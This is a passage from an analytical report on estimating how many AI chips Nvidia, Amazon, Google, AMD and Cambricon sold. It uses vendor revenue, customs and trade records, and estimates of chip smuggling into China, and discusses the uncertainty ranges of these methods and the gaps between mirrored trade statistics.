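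Next comes the split by model, which relies on what Nvidia's executives tell investors. The older Hopper generation brought in only about $2 billion that quarter and the H20 about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. Nearly all the rest was Blackwell, and the upgraded B300 made up two-thirds of that. With Epoch AI's price ranges, the calculation is:

| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Chips at the middle price |
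|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $26.5 billion | $38,000–49,000 | 613,000 |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 355,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $2.0 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 78,000 |
| H20 | $0.05 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | $41.7 billion | | 1,050,000 |

If every price were at the top of its range, the total would be about 930,000 chips, and if every price were at the bottom, 1.19 million. Epoch AI accounts for this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. A program picks a random value for each uncertain number, such as a price or a chip model's share of revenue, calculates the chip count, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI uses the median result as its estimate and the middle 90% of results as its range.

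### Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips

Nvidia has published sales figures that can be used to test this method. In late 2025, Jensen Huang said the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion, not counting China. That works out to $25,000 each, close to the prices analysts were reporting by 2024. But Epoch AI gets about $126 billion when it adds up the share of each quarter's compute revenue that it attributes to Hopper. At $25,000 each, that corresponds to 5 million GPUs, a difference too large to be explained by rounding. At $30,000 each, it corresponds to 4.2 million, which would round to Huang's figure.

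Epoch AI doesn't fully explain the extra $26 billion. Huang may have been rounding loosely. Nvidia also sells some complete servers, whose price covers more than the GPUs, but this doesn't seem to account for the whole difference. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that an H100 server cost about $34,000 per GPU, and the GPUs alone about $24,000 each. If a fifth of the $126 billion came from servers at the higher price and the rest from GPUs at the lower one, Nvidia would still have sold 4.9 million GPUs. Some of the extra revenue may have come from the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU that Epoch AI counts as Hopper for simplicity. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023, so it probably explains only a small part. Epoch AI may also have assigned too little revenue to the A100 or to Blackwell.

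Its model assumes that a Hopper GPU cost $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023, falling to $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. The results through October 2025 compare with Nvidia's figures as follows:

| Generation | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's disclosure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

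The Hopper result is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because Epoch AI set its prices partly to fit Nvidia's disclosure. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found a bug in January 2026 that had made its program use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to where it had started. This was a sensible use of good evidence, but it means the estimate can't also be tested against that disclosure.

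The estimated 2.54 million Blackwell chips contain about 5.1 million dies, well short of the 6 million that Huang counted. That gap is too large to come from rounding, but a price error could explain it. Epoch AI's estimates imply Blackwell revenue of about $100 billion, or roughly $39,000 per GPU. Dividing the same revenue by 3 million GPUs gives about $33,000 each, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's price range for the B200.

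That price is possible. Estimates for a 72-GPU rack of B200s run from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Nvidia counts part of that money as networking revenue, and other companies supply parts for some racks. HSBC analysts estimate a price of $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU when two are sold with a processor. Epoch AI also prices every Blackwell GPU as if it were part of such a system, though Nvidia sells some on their own for less.

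Alternatively, Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Moving the revenue from the 300,000 surplus Hoppers to Blackwell would add about 220,000 Blackwells, roughly half of those missing.

The two errors nearly cancel out in the number of chips, but less so in computing capacity, because a Blackwell is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Epoch AI's estimate of total capacity is around 7% below what Nvidia's figures imply. Misjudging the mix of Hopper and Blackwell chips can push the two estimates in opposite directions. If an analyst mistakenly assigned $10 billion of B200 sales to Hopper, the estimated count would rise by about 120,000 chips and the estimated capacity would fall by about 280,000 H100e.

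### Amazon's Trainium2

Amazon doesn't sell its Trainium chips, so there is no revenue to divide by a price. Epoch AI based its estimate on data centres instead. In January 2026, it estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. On 5 February, Amazon announced that it had more than 1.4 million, so the estimate was too high, at about 1.8 times the announced figure.

The evidence came largely from two sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Using satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI estimated that they held about 714,000 and 320,000 chips at the end of 2025. It then had to guess how many chips were elsewhere. In a version of the calculation that it has since published, it assumes that the two sites held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all of them:

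Total = chips at the two sites ÷ sites' share of Anthropic's chips ÷ Anthropic's share of all chips

The median estimate is 1.9 million chips, with a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. The midpoints of the two assumed ranges imply that the sites held about 58% of all Trainium2 chips. If the site estimates and Amazon's total are both right, the actual share was 74%. The original estimate of 2.5 million would have required a share of only 41%.

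So the most likely mistake was overestimating the number of chips outside the two sites when scaling up the count. The count at the sites could also have been too high, since Epoch AI's range for Indiana alone runs from 500,000 to 1 million, but it still gave a reasonable minimum. The bank Morgan Stanley had made a more accurate forecast a year earlier, using TSMC's packaging allocations. It expected TSMC to make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, which Epoch AI considers quite consistent with Amazon's total.

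Epoch AI adopted the 1.4 million figure in March 2026, but suggests that ambiguities in Amazon's statement could add an error of about 10%. Amazon said the chips had "landed", which could mean they had arrived or were running, and it was speaking in February, not at the end of December.

Amazon's other chips are even harder to count. Estimates of how many older Trainium and Inferentia chips it deployed in 2024 range from about 200,000 to 1 million. Each is about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2, so even a million of them would make up no more than a fifth of the capacity of Amazon's own chips. Epoch AI left out the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence.

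### Google's TPUs

Google's purchases of custom AI chips show up in Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives have said custom AI chips make up 65% to 70% of this and networking the rest, which gives about $8 billion to $8.5 billion for custom chips. Broadcom's other large customer that year was Meta, which reported spending about $1 billion with the company. That leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Similar reasoning gives about $12 billion for Google in 2025.

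Nobody publishes what Google pays for a TPU, so Epoch AI builds up the price from manufacturing costs. It estimates the cost of the logic die, the memory, the packaging and the remaining parts, then adds Broadcom's profit:

Price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The gross margin is the share of the price left after the cost of making the chip. Epoch AI thinks Broadcom's margin on TPUs is around 60% but could be anywhere from 50% to 65%. This makes a big difference. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and for about $14,300 at 65%. The estimates for recent TPUs are:

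| TPU | Manufacturing cost | Price to Google | Median price | Chips per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | 370,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | 167,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | 244,000 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | 83,000 |

One research firm's price estimates closely match Epoch AI's medians for the v5e, v5p and v6e. For the v7, the same firm gave $8,000, while others reported $12,000 and $13,000. Using $8,000 instead of $12,000 would raise the estimated number of v7s by half.

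The last column shows why the mix of TPU models matters so much, and Google says little about it. Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts, who told it that production switches quickly from one generation to the next. In January 2026, it revised its estimates to assume faster switches and slightly lower margins. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their total computing capacity rose by 36% because more of them were now counted as advanced models.

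Google's share of Broadcom's revenue is also getting harder to isolate. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Broadcom is now increasing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue reached $16.7 billion in the fiscal quarter that ended around the end of July 2026, according to TIKR's *Google, Anthropic and OpenAI Just Locked In Broadcom's Q3 Earnings Through 2028*, and the company forecast $21.7 billion for the next quarter.

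These figures allow a rough check on the 800,000 TPUs that Epoch AI estimates Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026. If custom chips still made up 65% to 70% of the $16.7 billion, they brought in about $11 billion. That would be around $14,000 per TPU, provided that both figures cover the same three months. The actual average should be lower, since some of that revenue came from chips made for OpenAI and Meta. With a median of $12,000 for the v7, the estimate looks plausible. But Broadcom also began shipping a newer TPU, the v8i, that quarter (CRN), so the v7's price may already be a poor guide to the average.

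### AMD and Cambricon

AMD reports a single revenue figure for its data-centre division, which sells both ordinary server processors and Instinct GPUs, its AI chips. But it has disclosed that Instinct revenue passed $1 billion in the second quarter of 2024 and $5 billion for the whole year, when the division's total was $12.6 billion. Epoch AI estimates Instinct revenue for the other quarters by assuming that its share of the division's revenue rose steadily from about 30% to 47%.

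AMD made no similar disclosure for 2025, and the share varied during the year. US export controls blocked a chip that AMD had designed for China, and demand for its MI325X was unexpectedly weak. Epoch AI estimates second-quarter Instinct revenue at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. It puts the price of an MI325X at $10,000 to $20,000, a wide range because large buyers probably got discounts. If the MI325X had been the only Instinct GPU AMD sold that quarter, it could have shipped anywhere from 40,000 to 130,000 of them.

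New models change the conversion again. AMD's next generation arrived in the third quarter of 2025 at $22,000 to $30,000 per GPU. A billion dollars of revenue represents about 67,000 GPUs at $15,000 each, but 40,000 at $25,000. An analyst who was slow to notice the change would count too many GPUs but might underestimate their total computing capacity, because the new ones are faster.

Unlike the larger designers, Huawei's rival Cambricon publishes unit counts in its annual report. It reported making 127,673 units in 2025 and selling 117,436. These totals cover all its products, so Epoch AI has to separate the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip, from small chips for other devices. Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 Siyuan 590s, which together provide about 29,000 H100e.

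Epoch AI calculates from the growth rates in the report that Cambricon made about 25,000 units in 2024 and sold about 39,000. It separates Siyuan 590s from small chips by treating all 25,000 units made as 590s and the other 14,000 sold as small chips. This method is weak because the production figure, like the sales figure, covers all products, so the other 14,000 may be units that Cambricon had made earlier.

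For 2024, this leaves doubt about how many of the 39,000 were AI chips, although other evidence supports the lower number. Independent estimates put sales of the Siyuan 590 at 25,000 to 26,000. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000, or 80% of 25,000. That is close to the 79% of Cambricon's revenue that came from its largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance. The problem hardly matters for 2025, because Epoch AI subtracts only about 7,000 small chips. Even if every unit sold had been a Siyuan 590, Epoch AI's estimate would be only 6% too low.

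Cambricon's sales also show how an outdated price can distort a chip count. Epoch AI's figures imply that the average Siyuan 590 sold for about 46,600 yuan in 2024 and 58,800 yuan in 2025. ByteDance probably got a discount in 2024 as the first big buyer, and demand grew after the United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. Dividing the 2025 revenue of 6.48 billion yuan by the 2024 price gives 139,000 chips, which is 26% above Epoch AI's estimate and more than Cambricon made that year.

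### Why the ranges span a factor of two

Epoch AI's 90% range typically extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but each number in the calculation can be less uncertain than that. Suppose AI chip revenue could be off by a factor of 1.2, and a chip model's share of that revenue and its price by a factor of 1.25 each. If all three errors pushed the count in the same direction, it would be off by a factor of almost 1.9. Independent errors rarely all do so, and a simulation would put the combined error at a factor of about 1.44 in either direction, so the top of the range would be about twice the bottom.

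The range of estimates is narrower when the vendor reports more detail. For the third quarter of 2022, the data behind Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* give a median of 215,200 A100s and a range of 165,507 to 279,450, a factor of 1.7. Most of that spread comes from Epoch AI's price range for the A100, $10,000 to $15,000, because Nvidia reported the revenue and sold few other AI chips at the time. For one older TPU in late 2022, the range is 12,558 to 31,242, a factor of 2.5. For that estimate, the simulation also had to vary Google's share of Broadcom's revenue, the manufacturing cost, the margin and the product mix.

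These ranges cover only the uncertainty that Epoch AI built into its assumptions. Nvidia's totals for Hopper and Blackwell are both well within a factor of 1.5 of Epoch AI's estimates. But Amazon announced 1.4 million chips, and a typical range around the estimate of 2.5 million would have started well above that, at about 1.7 million. Three comparisons are too few to show how often actual totals fall outside the ranges, especially as one of the totals influenced the estimate it is compared with.

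Adding up many quarters doesn't necessarily make the total more accurate. Errors in a single quarter's product mix may cancel over a year, but if the assumed price of a B300 is 10% too high, the count will be too low in every quarter that Nvidia sells it. The same problem would arise when checking a large buyer's declared chips, since the buyer may have paid well below the average price.

### Nvidia's results for late 2026

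In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that this included the first $20 billion from Vera Rubin, the system built around the new Rubin GPUs. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) points out that Nvidia gave neither the number shipped nor an average price. The $20 billion would represent 400,000 Rubin GPUs if revenue per GPU was $50,000, or 250,000 if it was $80,000.

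*Nvidia Networking Revenue Hits $14.8B, Up 199%* reports networking revenue of $14.8 billion for the quarter to April 2026, about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share still held, subtracting networking, software and Vera Rubin would leave about $64 billion. At Epoch AI's B300 prices, this would be roughly 1.3 million to 1.7 million GPUs.

That count is probably a little high, because Nvidia's data-centre products now include more than GPUs. Nvidia (2026) lists a separate Vera processor for AI agents and the Groq 3 LPX, a different kind of AI chip that analysts need to price separately. They will also have to update their GPU prices, since Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year.

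Quarters can also differ in length, which distorts comparisons of revenue. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of fiscal 2027 and forecasts $130 billion for the fourth, an increase of 12%. But the fourth quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Revenue per week would grow by only about 4%.

Nvidia now also divides its data-centre revenue between the largest cloud companies, which it calls hyperscale, and all other customers. This split may help in working out who owns the chips, but Nvidia has changed which companies it counts as hyperscale. It first reported hyperscale revenue of $37.9 billion for the quarter to April 2026. Three months later it moved one unnamed company into that category, which raised the figure for the same quarter to $43.1 billion. Total data-centre revenue stayed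 at $75.2 billion, so the change wouldn't affect an estimate of all chips sold, but it would raise an estimate of the largest cloud companies' purchases by 14%. Neither category identifies the country where the chips ended up.

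## Counting chips from customs and shipping records

Nvidia's accounts are a fair guide to how many chips it sold, but not to which countries they ended up in. Customs records are better for that, because nearly every AI chip crosses at least one border before anyone uses it. For each shipment, a trader declares a product code, a value, a weight or number of units, the country of origin, and the country the goods came from or are going to. Statistical offices add up the declarations and publish monthly totals by code and partner country. The totals don't distinguish between chip models.

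### Product codes

Most countries classify goods by the Harmonized System, whose six-digit codes have the same meaning everywhere. Each country can add further digits of its own. AI chips and servers mostly fall under four codes:

| Code | Official category | AI goods it can include | Other goods it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units | AI servers and racks | Ordinary servers, small computer boards |
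| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | GPU boards, some servers | Graphics cards and other add-on units |
| 8473.30 | Parts of computers | GPU boards, server parts | Memory modules, cases, spare parts |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Loose AI chips | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |

A longer customs code doesn't necessarily distinguish AI hardware from other computer equipment. *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), a U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruling on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, lists 8471.50.0150 among its codes. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack with 72 GPUs, and racks of 72 slightly older Nvidia GPUs cost around $3 million each. Four months after that ruling, the agency listed the same ten-digit code in *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026) for a small motherboard with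 uses such as gaming.

The processor code, 8542.31, is even broader. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses it as a proxy for AI chips and puts world imports under it at $304 billion in 2023, more than twice the $126 billion that Epoch AI attributes to all of Nvidia's Hopper sales over several years. The code also misses every chip shipped inside a server. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calculates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chip output to meet its needs, but the country reports only 3% of world chip imports. Most of the rest presumably arrives inside finished products.

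The three computer codes give a better idea of the scale of AI trade. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a US Federal Reserve note, puts world imports under these codes at $322 billion in the first seven months of 2025, up from $135 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of the growth is very likely due to AI, but much of the total is not. Imports were already about $70 billion in the third quarter of 2022, when Nvidia's A100 sales were only about $2.7 billion by Epoch AI's estimates, less than 4% of that amount.

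The unfiltered totals also misrepresent where AI compute goes. The United States accounted for 40% of these imports in early 2025, but 72% of AI compute in Epoch AI's estimates. For China and Hong Kong, the shares were 25% and about 10%. Much of the difference probably comes from China's large trade in ordinary computers and their parts.

Analysts sometimes have to assume that AI servers follow the same trade routes as other servers. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Poised to Bypass U.S. Tariffs with 60% of AI Servers* (2025) cites an estimate that about 60% of Nvidia's servers for the US market come from Mexico. The estimate is based on all US server imports in 2024, regardless of who made the chips inside.

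The US government faced the same problem when it put a 25% tariff on advanced AI chips in January 2026. According to Consilium Law, the tariff applies to goods, such as Nvidia's H200, that fall under the three computer codes and meet certain performance thresholds. Declarations under this rule should let US customs officers separate AI hardware from other computers, but outsiders would benefit only if the government published the results.

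### Filters

Price is the most obvious way to pick out AI chips. A leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, while the average chip China exported in the first half of 2026 was worth about a dollar, according to *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion* (James, 2026). A few AI chips can therefore raise the average price substantially. CEIC, a data vendor, found that the average chip China imported from the United States cost less than $1 in 2017–18 and nearly $4 by early 2025. If ordinary chips cost $1 and AI chips $25,000, one AI chip in every 8,300 would bring the average to about $4. But higher prices for ordinary chips would also raise the average, and James reports that higher memory prices inflated the value of China's exports in 2026.

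Weight helps identify AI servers, since traders may count a single board and a full rack as one unit each. Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight GPUs, weighs about 130 kg. At $34,000 per GPU, it would cost $272,000, or roughly $2,100 per kilogram. An ordinary 25 kg server priced at $8,000 costs $320 per kilogram. An analyst could keep only shipments above, say, $1,000 per kilogram. This filter would still let through boxes of expensive processors or memory, and it would miss AI servers whose shippers understated their value. It works much better on individual shipments than on monthly totals, which mix cheap and expensive goods.

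A sudden change on a particular route can be more informative. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia were $3.4 million in March 2023, $402 million a year later and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. This trade was so small before the AI boom that ordinary computers are unlikely to explain much of the increase. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* puts the April figure at $2.74 billion and describes the goods as GPUs. It is reasonable to guess that the computers contained GPUs, but the figure also includes the value of the rest of each server.

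Some shipping documents do name the chip. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips named in the documents and trade data it could find, over six months of government records. This method produces few false positives if the descriptions are honest, but it misses any shipment with a vague or false description. C4ADS therefore says its findings almost certainly understate how many chips reached unauthorised users.

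### Invoices and repeated border crossings

In its accounts for fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed about $24 billion of revenue, or 18% of its total, to Singapore. It assigned this revenue by the address on the invoice. Nvidia said that customers use Singapore to centralise their billing and that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue. An analyst who treated the billing figures as deliveries would overstate the hardware sent to Singapore at least ninefold and understate deliveries to other countries by the same dollar amount.

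The mismatch alone is not evidence of smuggling, because a multinational company can buy servers through a Singapore office and install them in its American data centres. But revenue by country can't rule smuggling out either, because the invoice doesn't give the final location. A chip balance needs the delivery address and a record of any later move.

Customs records track physical shipments, but they can count the same chip more than once. Suppose a GPU board worth $30,000 goes from Taiwan to Mexico, where a factory builds it into a server that costs $40,000 per GPU. When the server enters the United States, recorded world imports have grown by $70,000 per GPU. A board that passes through Malaysia on its way to a customer elsewhere is also counted twice. AEI notes that UN statistics treat Hong Kong and China as separate customs territories, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong to the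 mainland appears twice in trade totals.

Mexico's figures fit this pattern. According to the Federal Reserve, its imports under the three computer codes and its exports to the United States under those codes both roughly tripled between the second quarters of 2023 and 2025. Many of the imports probably left again inside servers. An analyst could subtract exports from imports to estimate what stayed in Mexico, but boards may enter under 8473.30 and leave under 8471.50 at a higher price. Subtracting one code at a time would therefore overstate the parts that stayed and understate the servers.

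### Epoch AI's imports database

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced in October 2026, combines global customs records with estimates of domestic production. The method relies on the fact that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report. Taiwan's exports are therefore a good starting point, since almost every such chip installed elsewhere has to leave the island. Domestic production has to be estimated from other evidence, because a Huawei chip made and installed in China never appears in trade statistics.

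The US share of 72% covers the whole period since 2022. In the first half of 2026 alone it was 78%, according to 何. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing capacity, because more of its chips are weaker models. The average chip in China was therefore a little over half as fast as the world average.

Customs offices record the dollar value of shipments, so the mix of chip models causes the same problem as it does with vendor revenue. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, $1 billion buys about 87,000 H20s, which provide 13,000 H100e, or about 27,000 B200s, which provide 67,000 H100e. If an analyst mistook a shipment of H20s for B200s, the estimated capacity would be about five times the true figure. The risk of this error is greatest for China, the H20's intended market.

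Smuggling adds further uncertainty to China's share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's compute. The median implies that China has about 2 million H100e, or 10% of the 20 million that designers had sold worldwide. At the ends of the range, China's share would be roughly 8% and 15%. The US share would change by only a few percentage points, so the customs figures are much stronger evidence that most AI compute is in the United States than they are for the 10% estimate of China's share.

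Another dataset that counts clusters of chips instead of shipments gives a similar US share but a larger Chinese one. The Federal Reserve's chart of existing AI clusters, also based on Epoch AI's data, implies that the United States had 69% of the listed capacity in July 2025 and China had 18%. This is a weak test because the clusters represent only 10% to 20% of world capacity and the Chinese total includes only verified systems. A few large sites missing from either country's list could change the shares considerably.

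### Servers from Malaysia to China

A mirror comparison compares one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is $3.2 billion, or 84% of China's figure.

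Smuggling could produce a gap like this. US rules restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and since 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export advanced chips of US origin. A seller without permission has good reason to lie to Malaysian customs about the goods or their destination. The buyer has less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because China did not make these rules.

Malaysian officers have caught shippers making such false declarations. In June 2026, they found 72 AI servers in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The shipping papers described the servers as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit stop on the way to another Asian country. The servers were worth about 232,000 Singapore dollars each on average, an unusually high price for a component.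 Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a second case, in which the shipper declared servers as electric components. These seizures show that the method exists, but not how common it was. They happened after the period of the mirror comparison, and their combined value was less than 1% of the gap.

Trade between Taiwan and the United States provides a useful comparison, because there are no similar controls for shippers to evade. The Federal Reserve's data for January to July 2025 give these totals:

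| Code | Taiwan's exports to the US | US imports from Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $19.1 billion | $27.6 billion |
| 8471.80 | $32.7 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 8473.30 | $9.6 billion | $23.0 billion |
| Total | $61.5 billion | $59.4 billion |

The totals differ by only about 3%, but for 8471.80 the United States recorded 73% less than Taiwan did. That gap is proportionally almost as large as the one between Malaysia and China, but in the opposite direction. The most likely explanation is that the two customs offices classify some of the same equipment differently. For instance, one might classify a GPU board as a complete unit and the other as a part. The combined totals were further apart for 2024, when Taiwan recorded $54.5 billion of exports and the United States recorded $47.6 billion of imports.

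The Malaysian gap could therefore come from Malaysia recording servers under a different code. An analyst could test this by comparing the totals for all the computer codes combined. If Malaysia recorded about $3 billion more exports of parts to China than China recorded as imports, most of the gap would disappear. That wouldn't rule out smuggling, because a smuggler who declares servers as components creates the same pattern. Value per kilogram might distinguish the two cases if the shipper declared an honest price and weight.

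Differences in valuation rules explain very little of the discrepancy. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, while exporting countries leave them out. If these costs added 10%, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would rise to $0.66 billion. A dishonest or mistaken price could make a much larger difference, but would itself need investigating.

Timing can't explain much of the gap either. The United States recorded $1.4 billion more in imports from Taiwan than Taiwan recorded in exports to the United States in January 2025, and $2.1 billion less in February. Such differences tend to cancel out over longer periods. If trade were steady and every shipment from Malaysia took a month to reach China, the goods in transit at either end of the two years would be worth about $0.16 billion. If trade were growing, the delay would make China's recorded imports smaller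 than Malaysia's recorded exports, but they were larger.

Country of origin is a much more serious problem. International guidelines recommend recording imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by their last known destination, and China records its imports this way. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a distributor in Singapore, who sells them on to China, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia. Enough of this trade would produce the whole gap without anyone breaking the law. Comparing China's imports of Malaysian-made servers with Malaysia's exports to Singapore and Hong Kong would show whether this was possible, though not whether the same servers were in both sets of records.

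The same rule complicates the smuggling explanation. A server assembled in Taiwan and resold in Malaysia is still Taiwanese, so Chinese customs should record it as an import from Taiwan. Smuggled servers could account for the gap only if a Malaysian factory assembled them or their papers gave Malaysia as their origin, by mistake or on purpose. Both are plausible, since Malaysia has a large electronics industry and smugglers falsify other details. But correctly labelled Taiwanese servers resold in Malaysia would not show up in this comparison.

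Re-exports can also add to the gap, because countries normally leave goods in simple transit out of their trade statistics. A server that stays in an airport's free trade zone for a few days may never count as a Malaysian export. If the Chinese importer then names Malaysia as the origin, the server's whole value appears as a discrepancy. Legal transit and smuggling can look identical here, as in the June seizure, where Malaysia was only a stop along the way according to the papers.

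Smuggling is a reasonable explanation for a good part of the $3.2 billion, given the motive and the seizures, but the two national totals aren't enough to show how much. Matching individual shipments would provide much stronger evidence. If Chinese import papers and Malaysian export papers listed the same serial numbers with different descriptions, an innocent difference in national statistics would no longer explain the mismatch.

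If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, it would be about 94,000 H100s at $34,000 per GPU, including the server. That is roughly a seventh of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to China through 2025. The gap is also smaller than the $4.6 billion of computers that Taiwan sent to Malaysia in March and April 2025 alone. Most of the hardware on that route must have stayed in Malaysia, gone to other countries, or entered China without being recorded there as servers from Malaysia.

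## Diversion: smuggled, stockpiled and remotely rented chips

Sales and customs records show where a seller sent a chip. They can mislead if someone later smuggles the chip abroad, leaves it in a warehouse or rents it to a foreign company. Smuggling makes the national figures wrong but leaves the world total unchanged. Stockpiling means that sales figures overstate the number of chips running. With remote access, someone in another country or company uses the chips over a network, so the recorded locations remain correct but don't show who benefits from the chips.

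Suppose country A imports 100,000 chips and country B imports none. Smugglers take 30,000 of them from A to B, owners in A keep 20,000 in storage, and data centres in A rent 25,000 to companies from B:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the import records | 100,000 | 0 |
| Chips inside the country | 70,000 | 30,000 |
| Chips running inside the country | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Chips that the country's companies use | 25,000 | 55,000 |

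A has more than twice as many chips as B, but B's companies use more than twice as many as A's.

A chip can also be both smuggled and rented, so an analyst who added all smuggled chips to all rented ones would count it twice. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, someone smuggled the servers in before renting them out.

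### Estimates of smuggling into China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. CNAS simulated two smuggling channels. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and re-export them. In the other, cloud companies set up as fronts place large orders and re-export part of them. CNAS based the number of fronts and the size of their orders on reported cases where it could, but there were few such cases.

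CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implies a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable. Different sellers may have advertised the same chips, or chips they didn't yet have.

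Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains the method behind its median of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, which would be about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time. The report also converts earlier estimates to the same unit:

| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Total through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
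| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are closer in number of chips than in computing capacity. Adding CNAS's 2024 figure to ChinaTalk's 2025 figure gives about 378,000 chips, and Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 is 23% higher. In H100e the difference is 47%, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

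This agreement is weaker evidence than three separate counts would be, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's 2024 figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS. Trade data offer some outside support. The $3.2 billion gap between Malaysian and Chinese records is consistent with smuggling on this scale, though it also has innocent explanations.

### Why Epoch AI's range is so wide

A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from chips diverted and once from chips reaching Chinese buyers. For the diversion estimate, it added up cases from indictments and press investigations. They came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, which is the source of its figure of "nearly 300,000". Most of the cases are allegations that no court has confirmed, and two of them, involving Supermicro and Megaspeed,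 account for 89% of the capacity.

Epoch AI left out attempts it knew had failed, which could have inflated the list considerably. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes one alleged order for 750 servers worth $170 million that a company's compliance checks stopped.

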